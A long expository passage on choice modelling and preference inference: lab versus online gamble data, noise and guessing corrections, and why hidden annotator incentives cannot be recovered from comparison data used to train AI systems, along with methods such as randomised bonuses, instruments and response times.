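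Some of the increase is sampling error, however. Averages over 16 people are less reliable than averages over 90, so even a perfect model would score worse on choices13k than on CPC15. The network trained on online choices was tested against the same less reliable averages and scored 1.00, so the gap between 2.77 and 1.00 is a better measure of the laboratory network's shortcomings than the gap between 2.77 and 0.53.

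The random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and here it also received hand-made descriptions of each problem based on psychological research. It was trained on the same students' choices as the network but scored 1.76 online. Some of the network's poor performance online must therefore come from the network itself, perhaps because it had learned to make more extreme predictions.

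### Turning down the better gamble

The clearest difference between students and online workers appeared in problems where one gamble is better by almost any standard. A gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every amount of money, it offers at least as good a chance of winning that amount or more, and for some amount a better chance. Thomas and colleagues give this example:

- Gamble A pays $12 with a 5% chance, $14 with a 5% chance and $96 with a 90% chance.
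- Gamble B pays $12 with a 10% chance, $90 with a 5% chance and $96 with an 85% chance.

B may look attractive because it has two large prizes and A has only one. Adding up the chances shows that A dominates:

| Chance of winning at least | $12 | $14 | $90 | $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 100% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Gamble B | 100% | 90% | 90% | 85% |

Nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to pick the dominated gamble, whatever they think about risk. Someone who picks it is more likely to have made a mistake than to have an unusual taste. In 95% of the laboratory problems with a dominating gamble, people chose that gamble between 84% and 100% of the time. The corresponding range online was 62% to 97%.

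The same pattern held beyond these problems. The two datasets have few problems in common, so Thomas and colleagues compared the predictions of a laboratory-trained and an online-trained network on the same gambles. The difference in average payout alone explained about 42% of the disagreement between the networks, while the individual prizes and probabilities explained almost none. As one gamble's average payout rose above the other's, the laboratory network predicted more strongly that people would choose it, while the online network's predictions stayed closer to an even split.

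### Adding guesses and noise

This suggested that the online workers might want much the same things as the students but choose less reliably. Thomas and colleagues tested the idea by adding two numbers to the laboratory network. They supposed that some of the online workers guess, and that the rest choose as the students did but with more decision noise. The best fit to the online data had 27.6% of people guessing and multiplied everyone else's log-odds by 0.62:

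P(online) = 0.724 × L(0.62 × laboratory log-odds) + 0.276 × 0.5.

The value 0.62 is the scale parameter, k, and 0.276 is the share of blind clicks, q, both introduced earlier as ways to represent a change in care. Different combinations of k and q can predict similar choice shares, so 27.6% is not a reliable estimate of how many workers were inattentive.

Suppose the laboratory network predicts that 95% of students will choose gamble A. The odds are 19 to 1, which gives log-odds of 2.94. Multiplying by 0.62 leaves 1.84, or a probability of 86%. That applies to the 72.4% of workers who are not guessing, and they contribute 62 percentage points to the total. Half of the guessers also land on A and add another 14, so the model predicts that about 76% of online choices will go to A. The same steps give the other rows here:

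| Laboratory share | After noise | After noise and guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 63% | 59% |
| 95% | 86% | 76% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 86% |

An analyst who fitted a plain Bradley–Terry model to the 76% would rank the two gambles correctly but estimate A's lead at 1.17, whereas the students' choices imply a lead of 2.94.

The correction reduced the error from 2.69 to 1.49 on the online problems used to fit the two numbers, and from 2.77 to 1.53 on the problems held back. The improvement on the held-back problems is good evidence that the correction works beyond the problems used to fit it. The network trained online scored 1.00 on those problems, so the correction removed about 70% of the gap. It also raised the error on CPC15 from 0.53 to 1.43, as expected if the students chose more reliably.

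The improvement is large for only two numbers, but Thomas and colleagues needed thousands of online problems to estimate them, so the result does not mean that someone with only laboratory data could have predicted the online choices. The random forest's uncorrected 1.76 also suggests that part of the gain may come from making an overconfident network's predictions less extreme.

### What the correction leaves out

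The correction treats every worker who isn't guessing as equally noisy, and it applies the same two numbers to every problem. It also cannot predict a share above 86% for any gamble, because even if every student chose A, half of the guessers online would choose B. But online shares for dominating gambles went as high as 97%.

Luck accounts for some of the excess, since each online share comes from about 16 people making five choices each. The amount depends on how often workers repeat their own answers. If the true share choosing A were 86% and each worker gave the same answer all five times, all 16 would choose A in about 9% of problems. If the five answers were independent instead, the observed share would reach 97% in fewer than one in a thousand.

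The truth is probably in between. If workers always repeated themselves, chance alone would create an error of about 1.3 in a problem with a true share of 70%. That is more than the online network's average total error of 1.00, so workers must have varied their answers at least a little. By this rough calculation, sampling can easily turn a true share of 86% into an observed share of 90%, but it probably does not explain all the shares near 97%. Workers may have hardly guessed at all on some obvious problems, because even a hurried person can see that $50 is better than $10.

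The missing context matters for theories as well as forecasts. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used nearly 10,000 of the online problems to search for a better theory of how people choose. Their final model switches between different ways of valuing prizes and probabilities, depending on the gambles. For dominated gambles, it skips the valuation and predicts a fixed share of mistakes, learned from the data. Thomas and colleagues object that this part of the theory may describe the online workers rather than people in general, since the students made fewer such mistakes. Peterson and colleagues replicated their main findings with new participants and 1,000 problems, but they recruited those participants online too.

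### Was it the pay?

Low pay might explain the noise. Workers received a fixed 75 cents for 200 choices, however carefully they made them, so they earned more per hour by finishing faster. Students who had already come to the laboratory may have had less to gain from rushing.

However, the reward for choosing well was not clearly smaller online. Suppose one gamble pays one unit more on average, a shekel for a student or a dollar for an online worker. Only one of the student's 750 choices counts, so each better choice is worth 1/750 of a shekel to her, or about 0.04 cents. The worker receives only 10% of the dollar but makes only 200 choices, so if her bonus depends on one of them, each better choice is worth about 0.05 cents. If pay did cause the extra noise, the fixed part or the pay per hour is a more likely reason than the bonus.

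The prizes differed more in size. For a prize of 96, a student whose winning choice came up in the draw received 96 shekels, about $26, but a worker received only $9.60. Larger real prizes made Holt and Laury's participants more cautious. Neither guessing nor noise can represent such a change, so a difference in caution might account for some of the remaining error. Thomas and colleagues' analysis doesn't separate this possibility from the others.

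The laboratory and online studies differed in much besides pay. Students at two Israeli universities may be more used to calculating probabilities than American online workers, or may have different attitudes to risk. A laboratory has fewer distractions than most homes. Students also had more practice with each problem, although Bourgin and colleagues report that shortening the procedure had no significant effect on their models' accuracy overall. Online workers are not necessarily less attentive. Thomas and colleagues cite earlier research in which Mechanical Turk workers did better than university participants on a test of whether people had read the instructions.

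The comparison therefore shows that the context of a choice can greatly affect how well a model predicts it, but not how much of the difference was caused by pay. Even a perfect correction would not have settled this, because distraction, inexperience and haste could all produce the same two numbers. The experiment in Nairobi varied only the size of the bonus, and a hundredfold increase made students slower but hardly more accurate, which gives some reason to doubt that pay explains much of the difference.

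### Which models transfer better?

Models built on theories of behaviour might predict better in a new context than models that learn everything from data. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested this on certainty equivalents, the guaranteed amounts of money that people consider as good as a given gamble. Flexible machine-learning models predicted better than standard economic models when the training and test data came from the same domain, such as one group of participants or one type of gamble, but worse when the domain changed.

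The results for CPC15 and choices13k weakly support the same conclusion. BEAST was less accurate than the laboratory network on CPC15, but its online error was slightly lower (2.53 against 2.77), though both did badly. BEAST's psychological assumptions include no term for where people make their choices or how much they earn, so it could not predict that online workers would choose less reliably.

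Combining theory with machine learning has worked better than either alone in some tests. In the CPC18 competition that Plonsky and colleagues describe, the winning entry gave BEAST's predictions to a machine-learning model along with other information about each problem. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th out of 20. The competition tested entries on new problems under familiar laboratory conditions. The later paper *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) reports that a combined model of this type also generalised to experimental contexts that were not in its training data. This is encouraging for predicting choices in new settings, though good predictions there would not show which feature of the setting had changed people's behaviour.

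Andrews and colleagues also use a model's errors across several known domains to calculate in advance a range that should contain its error on a new one, with a probability the analyst chooses. The guarantee requires the old and new domains to be independent draws from the same distribution. A new group of annotators working under a familiar payment structure might come close to meeting that condition. If they work under a bonus that no annotator in the data has worked under, the condition fails and the range could be far too narrow.

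## Can incentives be recovered from choice data alone?

Thomas and colleagues knew what each group of participants had earned, and they still could not tell how much of the difference between the groups came from pay. A developer who has only a file of choices knows even less. Suppose many annotators compared answers A and B, and 73% of them picked A. Four invented accounts of what happened all predict that figure:

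| Account | A's advantage in base utility | Probability of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 1 | L(1) = 73% |
| A bonus for picking A, worth 2 | −1 | L(−1 + 2) = 73% |
| Less care, with the scale parameter halved | 2 | L(0.5 × 2) = 73% |
| 39% of people guess | 2 | 0.61 × L(2) + 0.39 × 0.5 = 73% |

People think B is the better answer in the account with a bonus, and A in the others. More choices between A and B would make the 73% more precise, but all four accounts could be adjusted slightly to match the new figure, so the data would never favour one account over another.

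### What can change without changing the choices

Comparing more answers does not reveal the bonus. Let t(X) be the value to an annotator of an unrecorded payment that comes with picking answer X. Then

P(A over B) = L([u(A) + t(A)] − [u(B) + t(B)]).

Utility and payment enter this formula only as a sum. For any other set of payments t′, the utilities u′(X) = u(X) + t(X) − t′(X) give every answer the same sum as before, so the choice probabilities don't change. An analyst can therefore start with any utilities, even ones that reverse the true ranking of the answers, and find payments that produce the same choice probabilities. Each new answer adds two unknowns, its utility and its payment, but only one sum to estimate.

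Halving k while doubling everything it multiplies also leaves the probabilities unchanged. This does less harm, because the answers keep their order and their values in money, but it means a fitted scale does not measure how much care people took. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which deals with training language models directly on comparisons, does not assume that a fitted scale recovers annotators' noise, because people also disagree when a task is vague or their preferences really differ. Its analysis also shows that variation in the length of answers can affect the fitted scale even when people's preferences are equally strong.

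Guessing is easier to detect because it limits how often even a much better answer can win. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 73% of the time. A should then beat C 88% of the time if nobody guesses, but only 79% of the time if 39% of people guess. Comparing A with C would therefore show whether people are guessing, as long as those who aren't follow the Bradley–Terry model. It would not detect the bonus or the halved scale, because A should also beat C 88% of the time under either of those.

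Evidence cannot change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with rival theories of gravity. If a developer initially thinks "no incentive" is three times as likely as "a bonus worth 2", she should still think so after seeing a million choices. This hardly matters in physics, where either theory gives the right predictions, but it matters here because the developer will train a system to produce answers like A or answers like B.

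### Why simplicity does not settle it

Choosing the simplest account, that there was no bonus, may not be justified. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that simplicity cannot in general separate what people want from how they choose. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair explains the behaviour if applying the planner to the reward function produces it.

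Any reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the observed behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward function and simply produce that behaviour. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the planner can include her behaviour in those situations too. A learner that acts on the wrong reward function can do a lot of damage. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

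Mindermann and Armstrong then ask whether a preference for simple explanations would help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. For an annotator who always picks the shorter answer, three of the simplest explanations are absurd or empty:

- She wants nothing, and her planner picks the shorter answer.
- She gets a point for picking the shorter answer, and her planner takes the action with the most points.
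- She loses a point for picking the shorter answer, and her planner takes the action with the fewest points.

Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each explanation in the list adds only a line or two of code to the behaviour, so it is about as simple as possible. A sensible explanation, for example that she values accuracy but skims when she is in a hurry, probably needs more detail.

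Even if the learner found the sensible account, simplicity would not distinguish it from its opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back produces the same behaviour and barely lengthens the program. For example, the same choices fit an annotator who wants accurate answers and usually recognises them, and one who wants inaccurate answers and usually fails to pick them.

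The argument has two weak points. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account takes a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore assume a language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. Second, they conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible accounts are much more complex than the empty ones. To support this conjecture, they note that a full account would have to give the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an arbitrary number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

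A commenter on Armstrong's post *Learning human preferences* questions the conjecture, arguing that stating preferences separately can make a description shorter. When hockey teams switch sides for the second period, a description that states each team's goal separately needs only a small change, while a list of the players' moves has to be rewritten. Armstrong replies that the division may seem simple only to people, who already understand each other's minds, and that researchers should test this. Even if the commenter is right, the argument would not rule out the opposite account, because it has the same parts as the sensible one.

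### Replies that make assumptions about how people choose

The usual reply is to assume something about the planner, most often noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often, as in the Bradley–Terry model. This rules out an annotator who tries to lose points, but not one who wants exactly what she picks, so a learner that relies on it will treat a repeated mistake as a preference. Mindermann and Armstrong report that noisy rationality fits several sets of human data better than older assumptions, but that repeated mistakes make it less accurate.

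Some researchers add specific biases to the model. Mindermann and Armstrong describe work by Evans and colleagues that inferred people's preferences together with biases such as planning only a short way ahead. They also describe a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and gradually adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. These methods can work well if the model can represent the person's real bias.

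Armstrong argues that even complete access to a person's internal workings would not be enough to identify their preferences. Suppose a diagram of the mind has one part for beliefs and another for preferences, both feeding into a part that selects actions. Without the labels, a reader could swap "beliefs" and "preferences" and the diagram would still make sense. Armstrong would add assumptions about what the labels mean, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting are signs of anger.

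After Armstrong presented this argument in a talk, Daniel Filan objected that it treats anything that affects decisions as a preference. He said the ordinary meaning is richer, since someone who prefers a thing is more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that the theory needs a richer notion, but thought a few such assumptions would still leave too many explanations. He hoped a small set of starting assumptions would let a learner use the large body of psychological research on biases.

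Filan's point answers the stranger explanations well, but it does not help much with hidden pay. The annotators in the 73% example choose sensibly given what they stand to gain, with or without a bonus worth 2. The two accounts differ over whether there was a bonus, and the developer could not learn that from a better theory of how people choose.

### When hidden groups can be recovered

An incentive that applies to only some annotators is easier to detect, because it divides them into groups. If a share s of the choices come from one group and the rest from another, then

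P(A over B) = s × L(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) + (1 − s) × L(u₂(A) − u₂(B)),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two groups' utilities, including any payment. Nobody has recorded which choices came from which group.

The analyst needs at least five answers to determine all the unknowns from choice data. With four answers, there are six pairs and so six choice probabilities, but there are seven unknowns (three utility differences for each of the two groups, plus the share s). With five answers, there are ten probabilities and nine unknowns.

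Even with enough equations, there can be more than one solution. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that with five or more answers there is almost always just one, apart from the order in which the groups are listed. They counted the solutions by computer at one well-behaved set of values and showed that the count is the same for nearly all others. Utilities drawn at random have zero probability of producing an exception. One exception is two groups with identical utilities, for which any value of s fits.

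This result is encouraging because the analyst does not need to know which choices came from the same person. But it assumes unlimited data and exactly two groups that each follow the Bradley–Terry model. With limited data, the signal can be hard to detect. In the earlier example of the button that was quicker to press, mixing the two positions changed a predicted choice share by only two percentage points. Without such strong assumptions about the groups, anonymous comparisons do not in general reveal even people's average utility, as described earlier. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also demonstrates this limit.

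Full rankings contain more information than pairs, but they too can fail to identify the groups in a mixed population. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, studied the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings, in which a person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. They proved that k groups are not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options. Two groups therefore need at least four options, and four are enough. Apart from rare exceptions, the number of identifiable groups rises to at least 6 with eight options and at least 24 with ten.

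Gormley and Murphy fitted four groups to voters' rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the groups as voting blocs. By Zhao and colleagues' rule, five candidates are too few for four groups, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well. Zhao and colleagues did not show that such a set exists, but they recommend checking before interpreting the blocs.

### Types with different possible choices

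Sometimes an analyst knows only how many people picked each option from a single menu. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition under which these totals determine how many people are of each type. It assumes the analyst knows which options each type might pick and which it never would, such as animal products for a vegan. For given choice probabilities within each type, the mix of types is identifiable, apart from rare exceptions, if the analyst can assign each type a different option that it might pick. If there is exactly one way to do this, there are no exceptions. If there is no way to do it, the mix is never identifiable.

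Two types of annotator, one paid hourly and one paid per item, might each pick either a long answer or a short one. The condition holds, since the analyst can assign the long answer to one type and the short answer to the other. As in the earlier example, suppose the first type picks the long answer 73% of the time and the second picks it 38% of the time. If annotators overall pick it 55.5% of the time, half of them must be of each type. The shares can't be recovered if both types pick the long answer equally often, since any mix would then give the same overall figure.

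The calculation depends on knowing the 73% and the 38%. If annotators paid per item picked the long answer only 20% of the time, an overall figure of 55.5% would mean that two thirds of annotators were on hourly pay. Kops and colleagues use choices from several occasions to recover both the mix of annotators and how each type chooses.

Kops and colleagues also study types whose choices depend on a hidden state. Suppose careful annotators always pick A, while hurried ones pick A only when it looks more polished than B, which happens 60% of the time. If c is the share of careful annotators, A's share of the choices is 0.6 + 0.4 × c, so if A gets 73%, about a third of annotators are careful. But if careful annotators also went by polish, A would get 60% whatever the mix, and c couldn't be recovered. The paper shows that with two types, two states and two options, the mix is identifiable, apart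 from rare exceptions, if and only if the types choose differently in at least one state.

### What answers with only two options leave out

Most preference forms make annotators pick A or B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what these anonymous answers show about why people disagree. They make no assumption about utilities or the logistic formula. In their model, an annotator may prefer A, prefer B or have no preference, which covers ties, refusals and pairs the annotator can't compare. If the form allows only two answers, the model assumes that an annotator with no preference picks A or B with equal probability.

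The model describes each question with three quantities. The average direction, μ, is the share picking A minus the share picking B. Persistent disagreement, τ, measures how much annotators' stable leanings differ. It is the variance of their personal averages, with A counting as +1 and B as −1. The last quantity, α, is the share of responses that express no preference. Anonymous choices determine only μ. The other two can take any values that are not negative and satisfy

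α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

For the 73% example, μ is 0.46. The share with no preference could be anything from 0 to 54%, and persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.79. These three populations, with invented details, all produce 73%:

| Population | Same annotator gives different answers when asked twice | No preference, if the form allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 73% of the time | 39% | 0% |
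| 73% always pick A and 27% always pick B | 0% | 0% |
| 46% always prefer A and 54% never have a preference | 27% | 54% |

In all three populations, two different annotators disagree 39% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this rate minus the rate at which annotators disagree with themselves is exactly τ/2, so asking the same person twice identifies persistent disagreement. Allowing annotators to answer "no preference" identifies α, but neither format alone identifies both quantities.

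A developer would want to treat these populations differently. In the first she could average out the noise, in the second she might give different people different answers, and in the third she should probably ask a clearer question. Saravanan and colleagues used artificial data to test rules for choosing among these responses. A rule that used only anonymous choices did little better than chance. Adding either format helped in some cases, but only adding both reliably gave the right response in all of them.

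Their results assume that annotators who are asked the same question twice consider it afresh each time. Someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it, which would make disagreement look more persistent than it is. Pay could also change how people use the new format. Annotators paid per item might choose "no preference" to finish faster, so a high α could partly measure haste.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis made a related argument in 2025 for going beyond choices between two answers. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they found that when groups have systematically different preferences, binary labels can mix the groups together so that no analysis can separate them without more structure. Saravanan and colleagues report that responses with three possibilities, or rankings, can solve this problem.

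An invented example with three answers shows how rankings help. In one population, half the annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. In both populations, annotators split evenly on every pair, so comparisons of two answers cannot distinguish the populations. A "no preference" button wouldn't help, because everyone has a preference. Having each annotator rank all three answers would distinguish them, because everyone in the first population puts B in the middle and everyone in the second puts A there.

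### Bounds when the options are unknown

An analyst may not know which options people had or considered. Someone who picks the only batch of work on her screen reveals nothing about her taste in work. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2021) shows that an analyst who knows the minimum number of options people considered can set limits on their preferences, even without knowing which options those were.

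Suppose a platform has three batches of work and shows each annotator at least two of them, but doesn't record which. Each annotator picks the batch she likes best among those she sees, and 50% choose batch A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. No annotator picks the batch she likes least, because she always sees another she prefers. So everyone who chose A ranks it first or second, and at most 50% of annotators can rank it last. By the same reasoning, at most 70% rank B last and at most 80% rank C last. If everyone had seen all three batches, the percentages would be the exact shares of annotators who rank each batch first. If some annotators might have seen only one batch and the analyst didn't know how many, the percentages would put no limits on how annotators rank the batches.

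Barseghyan and colleagues generalise this reasoning. For certain groups of options, the share of people who choose from the group cannot exceed the share who would find one of those options best on some available menu. They keep every description of preferences that passes all these tests, and prove that the data cannot rule out any of the descriptions they keep. The method allows any relationship between people's tastes and the options they see, so it still works if the platform offers better-paid work to annotators who care more about money.

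One study applied a choice model to households' car insurance deductibles, the amounts they pay before the insurer pays anything. The choices were compatible with low risk aversion, and at least a quarter of households were effectively indifferent to risk. But the model could explain the choices of more than three quarters of households only if they had not considered every deductible. Some earlier studies had reported levels of risk aversion that seemed implausibly high. If analysts wrongly assume that people considered every option, they can infer a strong preference when people only considered a few options.

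The same approach works for a hidden bonus. In the 73% example, A's total advantage is 1. If the developer knows that any bonus was worth at most 0.5 in either direction, A's base advantage must be between 0.5 and 1.5, so people think A is the better answer. If a bonus could have been worth up to 2 in either direction, the range is −1 to 3, and either answer could be better. The developer can rank the answers without knowing the exact payment if they know it was worth less than the total advantage.

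With richer data, the analyst can sometimes replace bounds with exact results. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (Barseghyan and Molinari, 2023) used each household's choices in two kinds of car insurance, one for collisions and one for other damage such as theft. Its model allowed for two types of household that judge risk differently, and for unobserved differences in which options they considered. The researchers could identify the share of each type and the distribution of preferences within it because prices varied between households and between the two kinds of insurance. They also had to assume that a household's attitude to risk was the same in both, and that the options it considered did not depend on prices or, within its type, on its degree of risk aversion. Most importantly, they had a record of the prices, whereas a developer with no record of bonuses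 does not know what incentives people faced.

### When the record includes the context

The options on offer can also change how people compare any two of them. Suppose 73% of people pick A when only A and B are available, but when C is added, 40% pick A, 40% pick B and 20% pick C. The log-odds of A over B fall from about 1 to 0. The Bradley–Terry model and its usual extension to larger sets cannot represent this change because they assume adding an option leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged.

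The model in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) lets each option raise or lower the utility of every other option offered with it. In the invented example, C lowers A's utility by 1 relative to B's. The analyst can calculate this because the record includes choices made with and without C. When Seshadri and colleagues applied the model to two widely used choice datasets, they strongly rejected the assumption that relative odds never change.

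Recording the options is not enough if the number of options never varies. Seshadri and colleagues prove that their model is identifiable if people choose from every possible set of each of two different sizes, as long as at least one size is neither two nor the full number of options. It is never identifiable from sets of a single size. In one of their examples, people choosing among three options pick the first 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model can fit those figures together with any choice probabilities for the pairs. Pairs are all one size, so these effects can't be identified from a dataset that contains only pairs of AI answers, however many pairs it has.

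An unrecorded bonus poses a harder problem than an added option, because the developer sees only an average over comparisons with and without it.

### From finding groups to explaining them

Suppose a developer has enough comparisons to fit two groups, perhaps with one of the latent-variable methods described earlier. In one group, the long answer leads by 1, and in the other, the short answer leads by 0.5. These figures match the earlier example of hourly pay and pay per item, but they would also appear if the first group were experts and the second beginners, or if the second group had read a guideline that asked for brief answers. Zhang and colleagues' result holds only up to the order of the groups, so even in the ideal case the fit produces two unlabeled sets of utilities.

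Measuring persistent disagreement does not identify its cause either. Saravanan and colleagues point out that it can reflect lasting differences in values or different ways of reading the task. As noted earlier, pay that never changes produces the same pattern. The cause affects what the developer should do. If people in the second group really like short answers, she might give them short answers, but if they skip long answers to save time, she should give their choices less weight or pay them to read.

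Information from outside the choice data can make one explanation more likely. Suppose the fitted model places 30% of annotators in the group that favours short answers, and the payroll office says that 30% of annotators were paid per item. The match would be striking, but it wouldn't show that the two groups were the same people. If 30% also worked on phones, where long answers are tiresome to read, the choices would fit that explanation equally well.

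## What further data would reveal the incentives?

The developer in the last example knew how many of the annotators the platform paid by the item, but not which ones. If the data identified them, she could check whether they favoured short answers. But if annotators had chosen how they were paid, she would still be comparing different kinds of people. A developer who can collect new data can avoid this problem by assigning payment methods at random.

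### Assigning pay at random

In an invented example, annotators know that a coin flip attaches a 10-cent bonus to one of the two answers on each item, and that they earn it by picking that answer. For one pair, 82% pick A when the bonus is on A, and 38% pick A when it is on B. If b is the utility of one cent, the log-odds are

bonus on A: u(A) − u(B) + 10b = 1.5

bonus on B: u(A) − u(B) − 10b = −0.5.

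Half the sum of the two lines is A's base lead, 0.5, and half their difference is the effect of the bonus, 1. So a cent is worth 0.1, the difference in quality is worth 5 cents, and 62% of annotators would pick A with no bonus.

Annotators have 10 cents at stake in both conditions, so they have no obvious reason to read more carefully in one than in the other. If the study instead compared a bonus with no bonus, they would have an obvious reason to read more carefully when offered the bonus.

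The calculation assumes that annotators weigh the bonus against quality. Some might instead choose whichever option earns the bonus. If 44% do that and the rest ignore the money, the same two percentages imply a base lead of 0.73. A third condition with no bonus would help distinguish these accounts, since we would expect 62% to pick A under the first and 67% under the second. Telling those figures apart would take many hundreds of choices. If the result were far from both, the bonus probably changed how people read or how they felt about the task.

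With 100 choices in each bonus condition, the 95% confidence interval for A's base lead runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. Narrowing it to ±0.1 for this pair alone would take about 1,050 choices per condition and $150 in bonuses. Spreading the choices over many pairs is cheaper if a cent of bonus affects choices equally on all of them, since the analyst then estimates b only once. Annotators also have to believe the coin flip is real, or they may take the bonus as a hint about which answer the developer thinks is right.

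Researchers can also randomise the terms of a hypothetical offer. Méango and Girsberger (2025), in *Just Ask Them Twice*, study surveys that ask people for the chance, from 0 to 100, that they would choose one option over another. They prove that two such answers per person are enough to find how willingness to pay for a feature varies across a population, if researchers assign the features at random. Earlier studies asked each person up to 42 questions.

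Méango and Girsberger applied their approach to students at two selective universities in Côte d'Ivoire, who considered jobs in the public and private sectors. If wages were identical, taking the private job would be worth a gain of about 60% of the average expected public wage to students at the top decile, and a loss of about 69% to those at the bottom. An average would have hidden this disagreement. But the students' choices were hypothetical, and Holt and Laury's participants were poor at predicting what they would choose when the money was real.

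### Combining hypothetical and real choices

Hypothetical questions can cover offers that nobody has made, and real choices show what people do when their choices have consequences. Transport and marketing researchers combine the two by assuming that tastes are the same in both and only the scale parameter differs. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed this joint estimation method around 1990, and Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test of its main assumption in 1993.

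In the earlier example of disturbing work, a cent had a utility of 0.08 and the content a utility of −1.2. Suppose the platform has only ever offered 20 cents extra for this work, and 60% of annotators accepted. The log-odds of acceptance, 0.4, could reflect a strong dislike of the content and a strong taste for money, or a weak version of both. The developer therefore asks annotators hypothetical questions about different rates, and 55% say they would accept at 20 cents and 45% at 10 cents. The log-odds from these answers are 0.2 and −0.2.

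The hypothetical answers imply that each cent adds 0.04 to the log-odds of accepting and the content subtracts 0.6, so it again takes 15 cents to offset the content. At 20 cents, the real log-odds are twice the hypothetical ones. The developer therefore doubles both numbers to 0.08 and 1.2, and predicts that 77% of annotators would accept a real offer of 30 cents. Without the adjustment, she would have predicted 65%.

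Joint estimation identifies only the ratio of the two scale parameters, because choices depend on the product of scale and utility. For example, scales of 1 for real choices and 0.5 for hypothetical ones fit these data as well as scales of 2 and 1 with every utility halved. Analysts can therefore say that hypothetical choices are noisier than real ones, but not how noisy either is in absolute terms.

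The assumption that both sources share the same tastes is the weak point. In the example, a single real percentage determines the ratio, so no data remain to check the assumption. If the platform later offered 30 cents and only 60% accepted, a difference in scale could not explain the result. Swait and Louviere's test makes this comparison formally by checking whether separate models for the two sources fit significantly better than one set of tastes with two scales.

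People may weigh money in particular differently in hypothetical choices. If an imaginary cent counts for only 83% as much as a real one, as in the earlier example of overstated prices, the content's value estimated from hypothetical answers would be 18 cents instead of 15, and no common multiplier would correct that. The developer could give money its own weight in the hypothetical data, but she would then need real offers at more than one rate to estimate its weight in real choices.

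### Using an outside change in pay

Sometimes a developer has records of real pay that nobody randomised. In another invented example, mildly disturbing batches pay 10 cents more per item than ordinary work, and severe ones pay 20 cents more. Half the annotators accept the mild batches and 40% accept the severe ones. If the records leave out severity, an extra 10 cents seems to lower the log-odds of acceptance by 0.4, which would wrongly suggest that annotators prefer less pay.

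An instrument, something that changes the payment but affects choices in no other way, can correct this. Suppose a client subsidises all disturbing work for a month, adding 5 cents to the payment for both kinds of batch. Acceptance rises to 60% for mild batches and 50% for severe ones. The log-odds of acceptance rise by 0.4 in each case, so each cent adds 0.4 / 5 = 0.08.

The same calculation works in two steps when there are many batches and the analyst wants a full choice model. First she predicts each batch's extra pay from the subsidy alone, which gives 15 cents without it and 20 with it. Mild batches always pay 5 cents less than predicted and severe ones 5 cents more. She then adds this leftover amount to the choice model:

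log-odds of accepting = −1.4 + 0.08 × pay − 0.12 × leftover.

The residual stands in for the unrecorded severity, so including it corrects the coefficient on pay. Statisticians call this a control function.

The economists Amil Petrin and Kenneth Train studied how households choose among antenna, cable and satellite television. Better programming attracts customers and tends to come at a higher price. Before they corrected for this, their estimates implied that higher prices increased demand. The corrected estimates showed the expected decrease.

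An instrument is easy to obtain if a suitable change has already happened, but a developer cannot prove from the data that the change was suitable. If the client paid the subsidy in December, when annotators needed money for the holidays, acceptance might have risen anyway. The method also requires a record of pay, because a developer who knows only the date of the subsidy can see that choices shifted but can't work out the value of a cent.

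### Timing the choices

Labelling software can easily record how long each choice takes. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer show in *Time Will Tell* (2021) that these times can replace assumptions about the shape of decision noise.

Suppose an annotator judges the same pair many times. On 60% of occasions A seems better by 1, and on 40% B seems better by 2. She picks A more often, but the average difference favours B by 0.2. Response times can help detect this mismatch if we assume that people choose faster when the difference they perceive at that moment is larger. If she takes five seconds when the gap is 2 and ten seconds when it is 1, all her choices of B are faster than her choices of A, which gives the analyst a reason not to trust the majority.

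The condition for concluding that she prefers A is that, at every time t,

the share of occasions on which she has picked A by time t ≥ the share on which she has picked B by time t.

Faster choices mean larger gaps, so the condition means that gaps above any given size favour A at least as often as they favour B. The average gap therefore favours A or is zero. The condition would hold if the example were reversed, with A ahead by 2 on 60% of occasions and B ahead by 1 on the rest. In the original example it fails for both answers, so the analyst can draw no conclusion.

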